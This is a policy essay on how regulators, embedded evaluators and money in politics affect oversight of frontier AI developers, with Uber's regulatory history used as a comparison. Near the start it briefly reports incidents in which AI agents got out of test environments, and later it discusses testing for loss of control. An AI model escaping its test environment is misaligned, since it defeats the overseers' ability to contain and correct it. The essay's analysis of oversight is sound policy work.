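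The Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine depends on turnover in the previous financial year, so it lags well behind current revenue for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. A fine in December 2026 would be based on 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, so the maximum would be about $138 million, less than Anthropic spends in a day. A fine a year later would be based on 2026 revenue, and the third quarter alone would add $510 million to the maximum. The power to restrict market access is probably a more serious threat than the fines.

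The first big test of these powers may be close. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed incidents in which AI agents got out of test environments. The report came 136 days after the date on the OECD's record of the OpenAI incident. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission was already questioning both companies, and that some lawyers thought the law's research exemption covered such testing. If those lawyers are right, the Commission has acquired strong powers over products but much weaker ones over testing, the stage at which the incidents happened.

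*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European experts in mid-2024 and found a consensus that the durability of AI rules would depend more on enforcement than on their scope or technical detail. Very few of the experts worked in industry, so this is mostly the view of officials, academics and campaigners.

### Washington moves faster

The US government responded within weeks to a new class of AI models, starting with Mythos, that could find security flaws in software extremely quickly. It had begun 2025 by removing constraints on AI, but Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the government was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models.

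President Trump's executive order of 2 June told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop benchmarks for deciding which models count as frontier models, Roll Call (2026) reported. The agencies would then set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Mondaq, a legal news service, notes that an earlier plan had allowed 90 days and that the order expressly rules out a mandatory licence. Testing could build on the work of CAISI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says CAISI already had voluntary agreements with major developers to test models for national security risks.

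The government started holding back models before the scheme existed. Within two weeks of the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive, and Anthropic took its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline for all customers. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) cited people close to the matter who said that agencies in the same department had tested Fable and approved its launch just days earlier. Anthropic objected that rival models had the same capability.

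OpenAI was next. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported the request on 25 June, and the next day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to a small group of partners. The restriction lasted 12 days, until the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, regards this as a licensing system in all but name.

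The speed came with very little explanation. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm that advises technology companies, found that the order sets no deadlines for the government's responses and defines no standard for designating a model. Because part of the record is classified, a developer has little chance of contesting the result. When the Commerce Secretary partly restored access to Mythos on 26 June, he credited Anthropic in his letter with "significant progress" on risks he did not specify, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the policy group ARI, describes the administration as regularly preventing releases based on "unspecified criteria".

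Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A public explanation of how a model finds security flaws could help attackers, and officials facing a new threat can't wait five years for a statute. But the government could keep the evidence secret and still publish the standard it applies, and the need for secrecy doesn't explain why one department approved Fable and then froze it. The administration was unclear mostly because it was improvising, and only partly because it was in a hurry. ARI's blueprint shows how a government could act even faster under clear rules. Senior officials could issue an emergency order immediately, but it would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

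Unclear rules also cause delays. A developer that doesn't know what officials are looking for can't fix problems in advance, and testers can't prepare the right tests. Holding back an American model also doesn't always keep a capability out of use. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* describes a later federal scheme, Gold Eagle, as close to a gate on access to new models. It notes that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, came out the same day and matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one benchmark.

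On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the companies promised internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord did not settle the criteria for blocking a release, but its promise of outside audits added to the pressure for better access.

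### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with much the same access as an employee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started on these terms and would publish its findings. The team has six people, with desks and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings.

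OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the access falls short of what Altman promised in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way, but it can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

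This is a clear improvement on June, when OpenAI had the legal right to block any of METR's conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. OpenAI didn't use that right to change METR's conclusions, but METR warned readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

METR accepts no payment for these assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Companies give it access and free use of their models, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves others. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to step aside. Gyges also thinks METR has too few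 people, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the plan a good step but say it lacks three features of bank supervision. The state or a levy funds the supervisor, so the bank does not choose whether to pay it. When a bank ignores a concern, the supervisor has a known series of steps to take, from a question to a warning to an order. Ultimately, it can freeze a product, block a dividend or withdraw a licence. METR and Apollo have no power to stop a developer, but they can publish their findings, and a developer that cares about its reputation may then stop voluntarily.

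Bank supervision can also fail. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Credit Suisse, whose Swiss supervisor had broad powers and years of concerns but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Even examiners working inside a bank can miss problems. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when a team of the bank's traders in London lost about $6 billion. Bank supervisors can at least measure a bank's capital against an agreed minimum, while AI evaluators have no comparable number for the safety of a model.

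Supervision can begin without a law. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, a club of banks that settled payments with each other, examined its members when rumours spread and suspended those that failed. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that AI developers could start with a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop a short list of actions, such as starting a training run above a certain size. As far as they could see in October, no developer had named an outsider who could stop anything.

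### The case for a power to block, and the knowledge problem

In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments should have this power. He modelled his proposal on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they carry passengers.

1. A qualified outside body tests every model trained with more than a set amount of compute.
2. The tests cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other risks.
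3. The government can block a model, or reverse its release, if the results show an unacceptable risk in one of those areas.
4. The law guards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government licenses and inspects. Amodei previously supported transparency laws instead, including several state ones, because he thought rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the real dangers. He believes Mythos has since made the danger from cyberattacks undeniable, and that biological risks may follow soon.

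Amodei also raises the main objection, which he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs, so their rules can be both burdensome and useless. He answers that the risks are now definite enough to test for. This answer works better for some of his four areas than for others. A tester can check whether a model breaks into a practice network, but it is much harder to test whether the model would one day escape human control. Even on the basic question of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could do, METR's estimates ranged from 11 hours to over 270.

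The June freeze supports both sides. Officials with the power to block a model used it in a way that looked arbitrary even to people who favour regulation, as a Hayekian would predict. But they lacked the published tests and legal limits that Amodei wants. In his essay, he also complains that new drugs take seven or eight years to get through regulators, partly because the system is built on the assumption that most of them will fail. An AI regulator that began with sensible tests could become just as slow.

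Hiring could supply some of the missing knowledge. ARI expects the government to sustain deep expertise, and thinks the volume of work will eventually be a bigger problem than competence as developers, models and risks multiply. That seems right for established tests but less convincing for new dangers, where even the developers' own researchers may not know what to look for, as OpenAI's two-month delay suggests.

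### Money, access, skill or authority

With twice as much money in June 2026, METR could have prepared more long tasks and measured GPT-5.6 Sol better, but it would still have lacked access to OpenAI's internal systems. With employee-like access, it might have recognised the problem before July. Better science would help everyone, including the developers. But even with more money, better access and better science, METR could only have published a warning and hoped that OpenAI listened. Similarly, AISI could not have made OpenAI wait for a proper test of GPT-5.5.

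Independent evaluators are limited most by their lack of authority. Lack of access comes next, though access is improving. Money matters least for now, because the sums are small and donors or governments could supply them quickly. The order is different for governments. The White House showed in June that it can stop a release within days, but it mostly lacks agreed tests and criteria for using that power well. The European Commission has had its powers only since August, and they may not cover the stage of development where problems begin.

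Authority also makes the other three useful, since a test that can delay a launch gives the developer a reason to provide access and the government a reason to pay for good testers. If legislators created that power, a shortage of money would quickly become a tighter limit on testing. Six people from METR can write a useful report about one company, but they could not examine every new model from every frontier developer before its release.

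## How money can delay or shape the rules

Legislators decide how much authority evaluators and regulators have, which gives developers a reason to spend money on politics. Lobbying and campaign money can delay or weaken a law. Governments may also hold back from regulating because AI investment supports economic growth. Developers can hire the experts a regulator needs.

Lobbying, economic dependence and hiring would each lengthen response time, but the evidence for each would differ. If lobbying worked, lawmakers would pass rules later or make them weaker than they otherwise would have. If economic dependence mattered, officials would drop or postpone rules to protect growth. If hiring mattered, public bodies would have long vacancies and start tests late.

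### Lobbying in Washington

The half-year figures below come from digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report on the companies' official disclosures. Meta's figure comes from Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Google | January to June | about $6.5m |
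| Microsoft | January to June | about $5m |
| Anthropic | January to June | $3.53m |
| OpenAI | January to June | $2.22m |
| Meta | July to September | $5.9m |

Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying spending and OpenAI nearly doubled its own, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years. The growth continued in the third quarter, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

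These sums are small for such companies. Anthropic spent about as much on lobbying in the half-year as it spent on 27 minutes of operations in the third quarter. A developer could keep lobbying at this rate through a severe funding shortage, so lobbying at this level does not depend on abundant capital.

The totals also don't show what the companies wanted. They cover chip exports, data centres and government contracts as well as safety rules. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harm. Anthropic, whose spending grew fastest of the four companies with half-year figures, favours stricter regulation than most of its rivals.

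### What the developers ask for

OpenAI's requests to the government have changed considerably. In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring approval before release would be disastrous, and asked for a light federal framework. By then, OpenAI had proposed to the White House that developers voluntarily cooperate with federal testers in exchange for relief from state laws.

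Anthropic has instead moved toward supporting stricter rules. In June 2025, its CEO, Dario Amodei, opposed a ten-year ban on state AI rules and asked Congress for a federal transparency standard. A year later, he was asking for the government to have the power to block AI releases.

Citation Needed's *Public First* notes that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting policies that would help its business. They may have a point, since a large company can afford compliance costs that a small rival can't. But a rule that helps Anthropic could also reduce risk, so a commercial motive doesn't settle whether Congress should adopt it.

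### The political committees and their donors

Most of the campaign money goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs, Leading the Future and Public First, spent most of the AI money in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one committee for Democratic races and another for Republican ones.

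| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $80.8m | about $30m by the end of September |
| Spent on House and Senate races | $37.6m | $26.4m by 1 December |
| Largest sources | Marc Andreessen, $25m; Ben Horowitz, $25m; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25m together | Public First Action, a nonprofit, about $24m; Dario Amodei, $1m |

The first column comes from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which compiles filings with the Federal Election Commission. Andreessen and Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm that invests in AI, supplied 93% of the network's money together with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. In April the network had announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The filings show much less, perhaps because the announcement included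 pledges or money for an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

The second column combines three Transformer trackers, *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, *Defending Our Values PAC* and *Public First*, and leaves out money that the committees passed to one another. About four-fifths of the column's total came from Public First Action, a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret. Anthropic has disclosed giving it $20 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic ruled out using its money on elections, although a restricted gift can still free a group's other money for campaigning.

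Individual donors don't always share their employers' politics. A Google DeepMind employee gave Public First $250,000, and an OpenAI employee gave $5,000.

AI super PACs together spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Meta has concentrated more on the states. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reported in February that Meta had put $45 million into a committee that fights state AI bills and was putting $65 million into two more, one for each party.

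Groups on both sides of the debate over AI regulation spent money on the midterms. Leading the Future raised far more than Public First, but it spent only about 1.4 times as much on federal races. POGO quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which is wrong about the midterms.

### One contest, from donation to result

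The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI developers. He was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district.

In August and September 2025, Andreessen, Horowitz and the two Brockmans each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million. The group passed $5 million to Think Big, its committee for Democratic races, in December and another $5 million in February, according to Transformer's *Leading the Future*. Think Big then spent $8.2 million against Bores.

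On the other side, Amodei gave Public First $1 million in May 2026, and four other Anthropic employees gave about $2.1 million between 8 and 11 June. On 12 June, Public First sent $2 million to its Democratic committee, which spent a total of $15 million supporting Bores.

Bores lost later that month, despite having nearly twice as much AI money behind him as against him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept one opponent out of Congress without replacing him with a supporter of deregulation.

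None of this shows what effect the advertisements had. Bores might have lost without any spending, or lost by more without Public First's help. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar voters who saw different amounts of advertising. The attack may have had more effect on legislators elsewhere, who now know that sponsoring an AI bill could make them targets too. If legislators dropped or softened bills after June, especially in states where the committees were active, that would be evidence of this.

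### Why a high win rate proves little

Suppose a committee backs 90 candidates who are certain to win and 10 in evenly matched races, and its money has no effect. On average, 95 of the 100 would still win. Measuring the money's influence requires knowing who would have won without it.

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Across all outside groups, the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard*. Yet only 44% of the money spent in the general election backed winners, because many of the largest sums went to losing candidates.

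AI committees mostly avoided competitive races in November. Sledge found that by late October they had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. The candidate Leading the Future backed most heavily in such a race was Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that crypto and AI committees together lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. Republicans generally had a bad year, so these defeats don't prove that AI money hurt any candidate.

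Much of the advertising funded by AI super PACs wasn't about AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one ad that praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". A candidate who wins on such a message has no mandate from voters to deregulate AI, but may well feel grateful to the donors who paid for the ads. Donors who want gratitude can sensibly support candidates who would win without their help. Even so, Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

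### The campaign to override state laws

The industry's main federal goal is pre-emption, in which the federal government stops states from making their own rules. Supporters argue that a developer shouldn't have to follow fifty different sets of rules. Opponents point out that Congress could remove the state rules without replacing them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | The House passes a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws |
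| July 2025 | The Senate removes the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 |
| August 2025 | Leading the Future launches |
| December 2025 | Backers fail to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill; President Trump signs an executive order creating a task force to challenge state laws in court |
| June 2026 | Trump and congressional leaders push again for a ban on enforcing state AI laws |
| November 2026 | Democrats win control of Congress |

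The June entry comes from a statement by the campaign group Demand Progress, which Radio Free (2026) republished. As of December 2026, backers of pre-emption have an executive order but not the statute they want. The order can't repeal state laws, so developers have to obey those laws unless a court blocks them. The next attempt to pass a statute will probably have to get through a Congress that Democrats control.

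Pre-emption could lengthen response time more than ordinary delay does. In the earlier example, a capability is in wide use after 6 months and an adequate rule arrives after 12. If Congress cancels that rule and takes until month 30 to produce an equally good one, the lag grows from 6 months to 24. If Congress enacts the replacement when it cancels the rule, pre-emption adds no delay and may help people in states that had no rule.

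The dates limit how much super PACs can explain. The moratorium passed the House before Leading the Future existed, and the network's $80.8 million has not secured a statute since. The executive order gave the network part of what it wanted, but the White House already agreed with the network, so its donors may not have changed anyone's mind. When the network launched, Fortune (2025) reported that it would align itself with the views of David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser.

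### When growth depends on AI

Even without lobbying, a government may be lenient with AI companies if it fears that regulation would cause a recession. Estimates of how much the US economy depends on AI investment vary enormously.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of US output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed about 39% of growth in the first three quarters to AI-related investment. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, put its contribution for the year at close to zero.

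Imports explain much of the difference. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on a data centre, including $70 billion on imported chips. The national accounts add $100 billion of investment and subtract $70 billion of imports, so only $30 billion counts toward American output. An estimate that ignores imports makes the economy look far more dependent on AI than it is. Furman also cautioned that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries grow.

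The political effect depends on what officials believe, and at least one has used the growth argument against regulation. In November 2025, Trump wrote that AI investment was helping to make the American economy the "hottest" in the world and that state overregulation threatened this growth. He asked Congress for a single federal standard and signed his executive order the next month. But he had already supported a single standard that summer, so he may have used growth to justify a decision he had made for other reasons.

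The administration's later behaviour suggests that economic dependence has only a limited influence on policy. In June 2026 the administration was willing to freeze Anthropic's newest models, despite the cost to one of the country's fastest-growing companies. Local voters seem even less swayed by AI investment, which can annoy the people who live next to it even when it helps national growth. Stan reports that in November voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

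### Competing for people

Developers can also slow oversight by hiring the people who would otherwise do it, even if they only want those engineers for their own work. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that about 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry in 2004, and nearly 70% did by 2020. Most of that shift was probably away from universities, since governments had never hired many new AI PhDs.

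Abundant capital matters more in hiring than in lobbying. The ordinary US civil service pay scale had a maximum of $195,200 in 2025, although agencies can pay some specialists more. Frontier developers also pay their staff in shares, which public bodies can't offer and which can rise in value as steeply as Anthropic's did.

Turnover could lengthen response time. Suppose a testing team with 20 posts loses five engineers a year. If each post stays empty for six months and each new engineer works at half speed for the following year, the team loses about a quarter of its capacity. A review that would take 12 weeks at full capacity takes 16.

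Public bodies would need to publish their vacancies, departures and testing delays for anyone to measure how developers' hiring affects oversight. Individual moves are weak evidence, because people go in both directions. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the UK AI Security Institute, and Jade Leung joined it from OpenAI. Tarun Chhabra went from the White House to Anthropic. A regulator may respond faster if it hires someone who has spent two years at a developer, because that person already knows how the company works.

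### Does money win?

The public mostly wants what the AI industry's largest committees oppose. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of Americans wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed AI development. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape several important races.

States have also passed laws that parts of the industry fought, though in California and New York the final rules were weaker than those the legislatures first passed. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a frontier AI safety bill on 29 September 2024 after OpenAI, Meta and others opposed it, and signed a milder one exactly a year later. If the opposition caused the veto, it delayed California's law by a year. But Newsom also made a reasonable objection, that the first bill focused too much on the size of models and too little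 on how people used them. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with much smaller fines than the legislature had approved.

Political scientists have found mixed effects too. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress. Roughly three-quarters found no significant effect or the opposite of the expected effect. In most such studies, it is hard to tell whether a donation changed a legislator's vote or rewarded a legislator who already agreed.

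*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and told a randomly chosen subset of them that the attendees were donors. Senior officials were at least three times as likely to attend when they knew this. Donations therefore buy access, although the experiment didn't test whether the meetings changed any policy.

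The best guide to the fight over AI rules may be *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), in which Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington. The side with more money won only slightly more often, and most of the time nothing changed, which helps whoever is defending the existing rules. Opponents of a federal power to block AI models only have to prevent a law, so a modest amount of money may help them a lot. Supporters of federal pre-emption are at a disadvantage because they have to pass a law to override the existing state ones.

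## Ride-hailing: growing before the rules arrived

When Uber began offering rides in San Francisco in 2010, many American cities limited the number of taxis and fixed their fares. Taxi owners wanted to keep those rules, and whoever defends the existing rules usually wins in politics. Uber and its rival Lyft started carrying passengers anyway, and in most places the rules changed afterwards.

Uber raised about $24 billion from private investors before it listed its shares in 2019, according to Wansley and Weinstein's *Venture Predation* (2023). Its drivers supplied the cars, so it needed few assets of its own. This makes Uber a good case for separating the effects of abundant capital from those of high capital intensity.

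### Too big to ban

Barry and Pollman (2016), in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, use that term for entering a business where changing the law is a significant part of the plan. The company starts in a legal grey area, often arguing that legislators could not have had its technology in mind. It then grows as fast as it can, so that by the time officials act it is "too big to ban". If they act anyway, it asks its users to defend it. (It also hires lobbyists, like everyone else.)

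Uber's pressure on regulators worked quickly in Virginia. In June 2014 the state's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop operating. Uber sent its Virginia customers the contact details of the official involved, who got hundreds of angry emails and spent the weekend answering them. Uber also hired a team of lobbyists. Within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone, and several weeks later the state gave the company a temporary permit.

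Barry and Pollman think the strategy needs a product that can add users quickly, without custom work or slow capital investment, and an easy way to reach those users. It helps if some users are affluent, since American policy tends to follow the opinions of high earners, and if others have a sympathetic story to tell. Low penalties also help. Uber repeatedly paid its drivers' fines in Paris, but companies are much more careful where executives could go to prison.

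Local rules are easier for a company to change than national ones, because it can choose where to challenge them and survive losing in a few places. Napster, which let people share music files, and Aereo, which streamed broadcast television, both needed their services to be legal under federal copyright law. They lost in court, where the number of their users didn't help them.

Finally, the company needs investors who will tolerate years of losses. Ample funding is therefore one of several conditions, and Barry and Pollman suggest that users willing to take political action may matter even more.

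### Uber's money and its legal position

| Date | Uber's money | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| October 2010 | $1.4m of seed funding | City and state regulators order UberCab to stop; it drops "Cab" from its name and carries on |
| November 2012 | About $50m raised in total | California fines Uber, Lyft and a third company, Sidecar, $20,000 each |
| August and September 2013 | $258m round at a $3.5bn valuation | California legalises ride-hailing in private cars |
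| June 2014 | $1.2bn round at about $18bn | Colorado passes the first state statute |
| July 2015 | Valuation of about $50bn | New York City drops a plan to limit Uber's growth |
| May 2016 | Valuation above $60bn | Austin's voters reject the rules the companies wanted |
| May 2017 | $4.1bn operating loss for the year | Texas overrides Austin's rules |
| September 2019 | Listed since May, at $82.4bn | California passes AB5, which makes it much harder to treat drivers as contractors |
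| November 2020 | Uber and four other companies spend about $205m on one vote | Proposition 22 exempts their drivers from AB5 |

Regulators noticed Uber within months and gave it an order, but they didn't enforce it. Uber had only $1.4 million at the time and could not have survived a determined effort to shut it down, so money doesn't explain why it got through 2010.

Uber, the richest company, followed its rivals. Sidecar came up with the idea of letting people drive passengers in their own cars, and Lyft made it popular. Uber's managers asked San Francisco's regulators to shut both of them down, according to Wansley and Weinstein. Its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, called every Lyft trip a "criminal misdemeanor", as Kang recounts in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024). Uber adopted the same model when the city took no action.

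California's utilities commission began writing rules for these services in December 2012, eight months before Uber's $258 million round. The rules it adopted in September 2013 required companies to get a state permit, check drivers' criminal records, inspect cars and carry $1 million of insurance. The prospect of legal status may have helped these companies raise money, since a legal business is a safer investment than an illegal one.

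Capital seems to have mattered more once Uber had a model to copy. Uber expanded from 60 cities to 250 between 2013 and 2014, or nearly four new cities a week, and each city had to work out its own response. The companies also lobbied state legislatures, which Kang notes was sometimes more effective. By 2017 nearly every state had a ride-hailing law, and most of those laws limited what rules cities could add. Like the AI industry's campaign for federal pre-emption, lobbying the states moved the decision to a level of government where the companies expected a better result.

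### From launch to the first rule

The table counts from the month a service using private cars began in each place to the month officials first adopted rules for it.

| Place | Service begins | First rules | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | June 2012 | September 2013 | 15 months |
| Austin | June 2014 | October 2014 | 4 months |
| Miami-Dade County | June 2014 | May 2016 | 23 months |
| Portland, Oregon | December 2014 | April 2015 | 4 months |

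These gaps differ from the oversight lag defined earlier, because a launch comes before wide use and the first rules may not be adequate. They do show that money predicts delay poorly. Uber was far richer in 2014 than in 2012, but Austin and Portland acted faster than California had, probably because they could copy its rules. After Portland sued, Uber also stayed out of the city for most of the four-month gap there. It had already started serving the suburbs, and Portland's mayor complained that it had "surrounded us".

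Miami-Dade took almost six times as long as Austin to deal with the same companies. According to Kang, the county had a well-organised taxi industry and rules that made competition nearly impossible. Customers had to book a hired car at least an hour ahead and pay more than three times the hourly taxi rate. Uber still had more than 10,000 drivers there, and it paid the fines and impound fees when inspectors caught them.

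In January 2016 Uber emailed its customers, threatening to leave if the county passed a strict bill. The sponsor withdrew the bill within days, and commissioners gave preliminary approval to a friendlier one by 10 votes to 2. By then the county had known about the problem for 19 months. A political fight caused the delay, and capital helped Uber keep operating in the meantime.

### Fares below cost

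Uber also used investors' money to attract users. Barry and Pollman describe how the company, which usually took 20% of each fare, cut fares by 25% in San Francisco and Los Angeles and covered the difference for its drivers. On a $20 ride, the driver would normally get $16 and Uber $4. After the cut, the passenger paid $15 and the driver still got $16, so Uber lost $1 before paying any other costs.

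Predatory pricing means selling below cost to drive out rivals and then raising prices. Wansley and Weinstein argue that start-ups have a new way to make it profitable.

1. Venture capitalists give a start-up enough cash to sell below cost for years.
2. The low prices drive out competitors, or at least win a dominant share of the market.
3. The venture capitalists, and often the founders, sell their shares to investors who expect high prices later.

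Early investors profit even if the high prices never come. Uber's operating losses from 2014 to 2018 totaled about $12 billion, or half of what it had raised privately. Benchmark, a venture capital firm that put $9 million into Uber in 2011, still made about $5.8 billion.

Sceptics doubt that predatory pricing often works. The traditional reasons, set out in a Competition Policy International column (2023), are that rivals may not leave the market and that new ones may enter before the company cutting prices recovers its losses. The US Supreme Court took a similar view in 1993 when it required plaintiffs to show that the company was likely to recover its losses. Wansley and Weinstein say plaintiffs have found that test nearly impossible to meet.

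Wansley and Weinstein also raise and answer three objections to their argument. The first is that rational investors wouldn't buy shares in a company that may never recover its losses. They reply that a small chance of a monopoly can be worth a lot, and that Uber's difficulties look inevitable only in hindsight. The second is that start-ups may have innocent reasons to sell below cost, since a ride-hailing app is useless to passengers without drivers and to drivers without passengers. But Uber kept its subsidies going long after it had plenty of both, and aimed some of them at Lyft. Its staff created fake Lyft accounts to find out what nearby drivers earned and outbid Lyft for them. The third is that investors other than venture capitalists could fund the same strategy. Wansley and Weinstein concede this, but think few of them are as comfortable with large losses.

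The argument about subsidies is convincing, but the explanation of why Uber won is less so. Weinstein told Fortune (2023) that Uber "prevailed through burning cash, not through being better". But taxi companies in most cities could not legally cut their fares, and many could not add cars, so Uber's freedom from those rules also gave it a large advantage.

Uber has since become profitable, with operating profits of about $1.1 billion in 2023 and $2.8 billion in 2024. That could mean the business was sound all along, or that Uber is now recovering its losses through higher prices. Ride-hailing fares rose 92% between January 2018 and July 2021, though a shortage of drivers explains part of the increase.

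Cheap rides put mainly political pressure on regulators, as every subsidised passenger might complain if a city took Uber away. It is hard to say how much this helped Uber, because neither Barry and Pollman nor Kang measures whether a company's funding or number of users predicted friendlier rules. They argue from well-known cases, which are less likely to include companies that regulators stopped early. A better test would compare many cities' decisions with how many residents used the service at the time.

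### Two votes on ride-hailing

Austin's experience hints at what such a test might find. In December 2015 the city council voted to require fingerprint checks for drivers. Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on a referendum to replace the council's rules, lost by 56% to 44%, and left the city. Kang points out that three-quarters of residents commuted by car and relatively few relied on ride-hailing. After the companies left, surveys found that most people managed without them, and smaller services that accepted the rules moved in. A year later the Texas legislature passed a statewide law that overrode Austin's rules, and Uber and Lyft returned.

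In California, the fight was over whether drivers were employees. Under AB5, in force from January 2020, workers counted as employees unless the company could show they were truly independent. Uber and Lyft kept treating their drivers as contractors, and the state sued. In August a judge ordered them to comply, but an appeals court put the order on hold. Meanwhile Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart and Postmates paid for Proposition 22, a ballot measure to keep their drivers as contractors with some guaranteed pay and benefits. They spent about $205 million, roughly ten times what their opponents spent, and won 59% of the vote.

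| | Austin, 2016 | California, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Company spending | Over $8m | About $205m |
| Share of the vote | 44% | 59% |
| Spending per vote won | About $200 | About $21 |

The companies spent about ten times as much per supporter in Austin as in California and still lost. California's voters may have been easier to persuade because many more of them used the apps, or because the measure offered drivers some benefits. The California result alone doesn't show what the $205 million achieved.

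But the companies could hardly have fought such a big campaign in a state as large as California without a lot of money, and their victory has lasted. The state's Supreme Court upheld Proposition 22 in 2024, and under its terms legislators can amend it only with a seven-eighths majority. A stricter employment law took effect seven and a half years after Lyft's launch, and the companies won an exemption from it ten months later.

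### The same money under different laws
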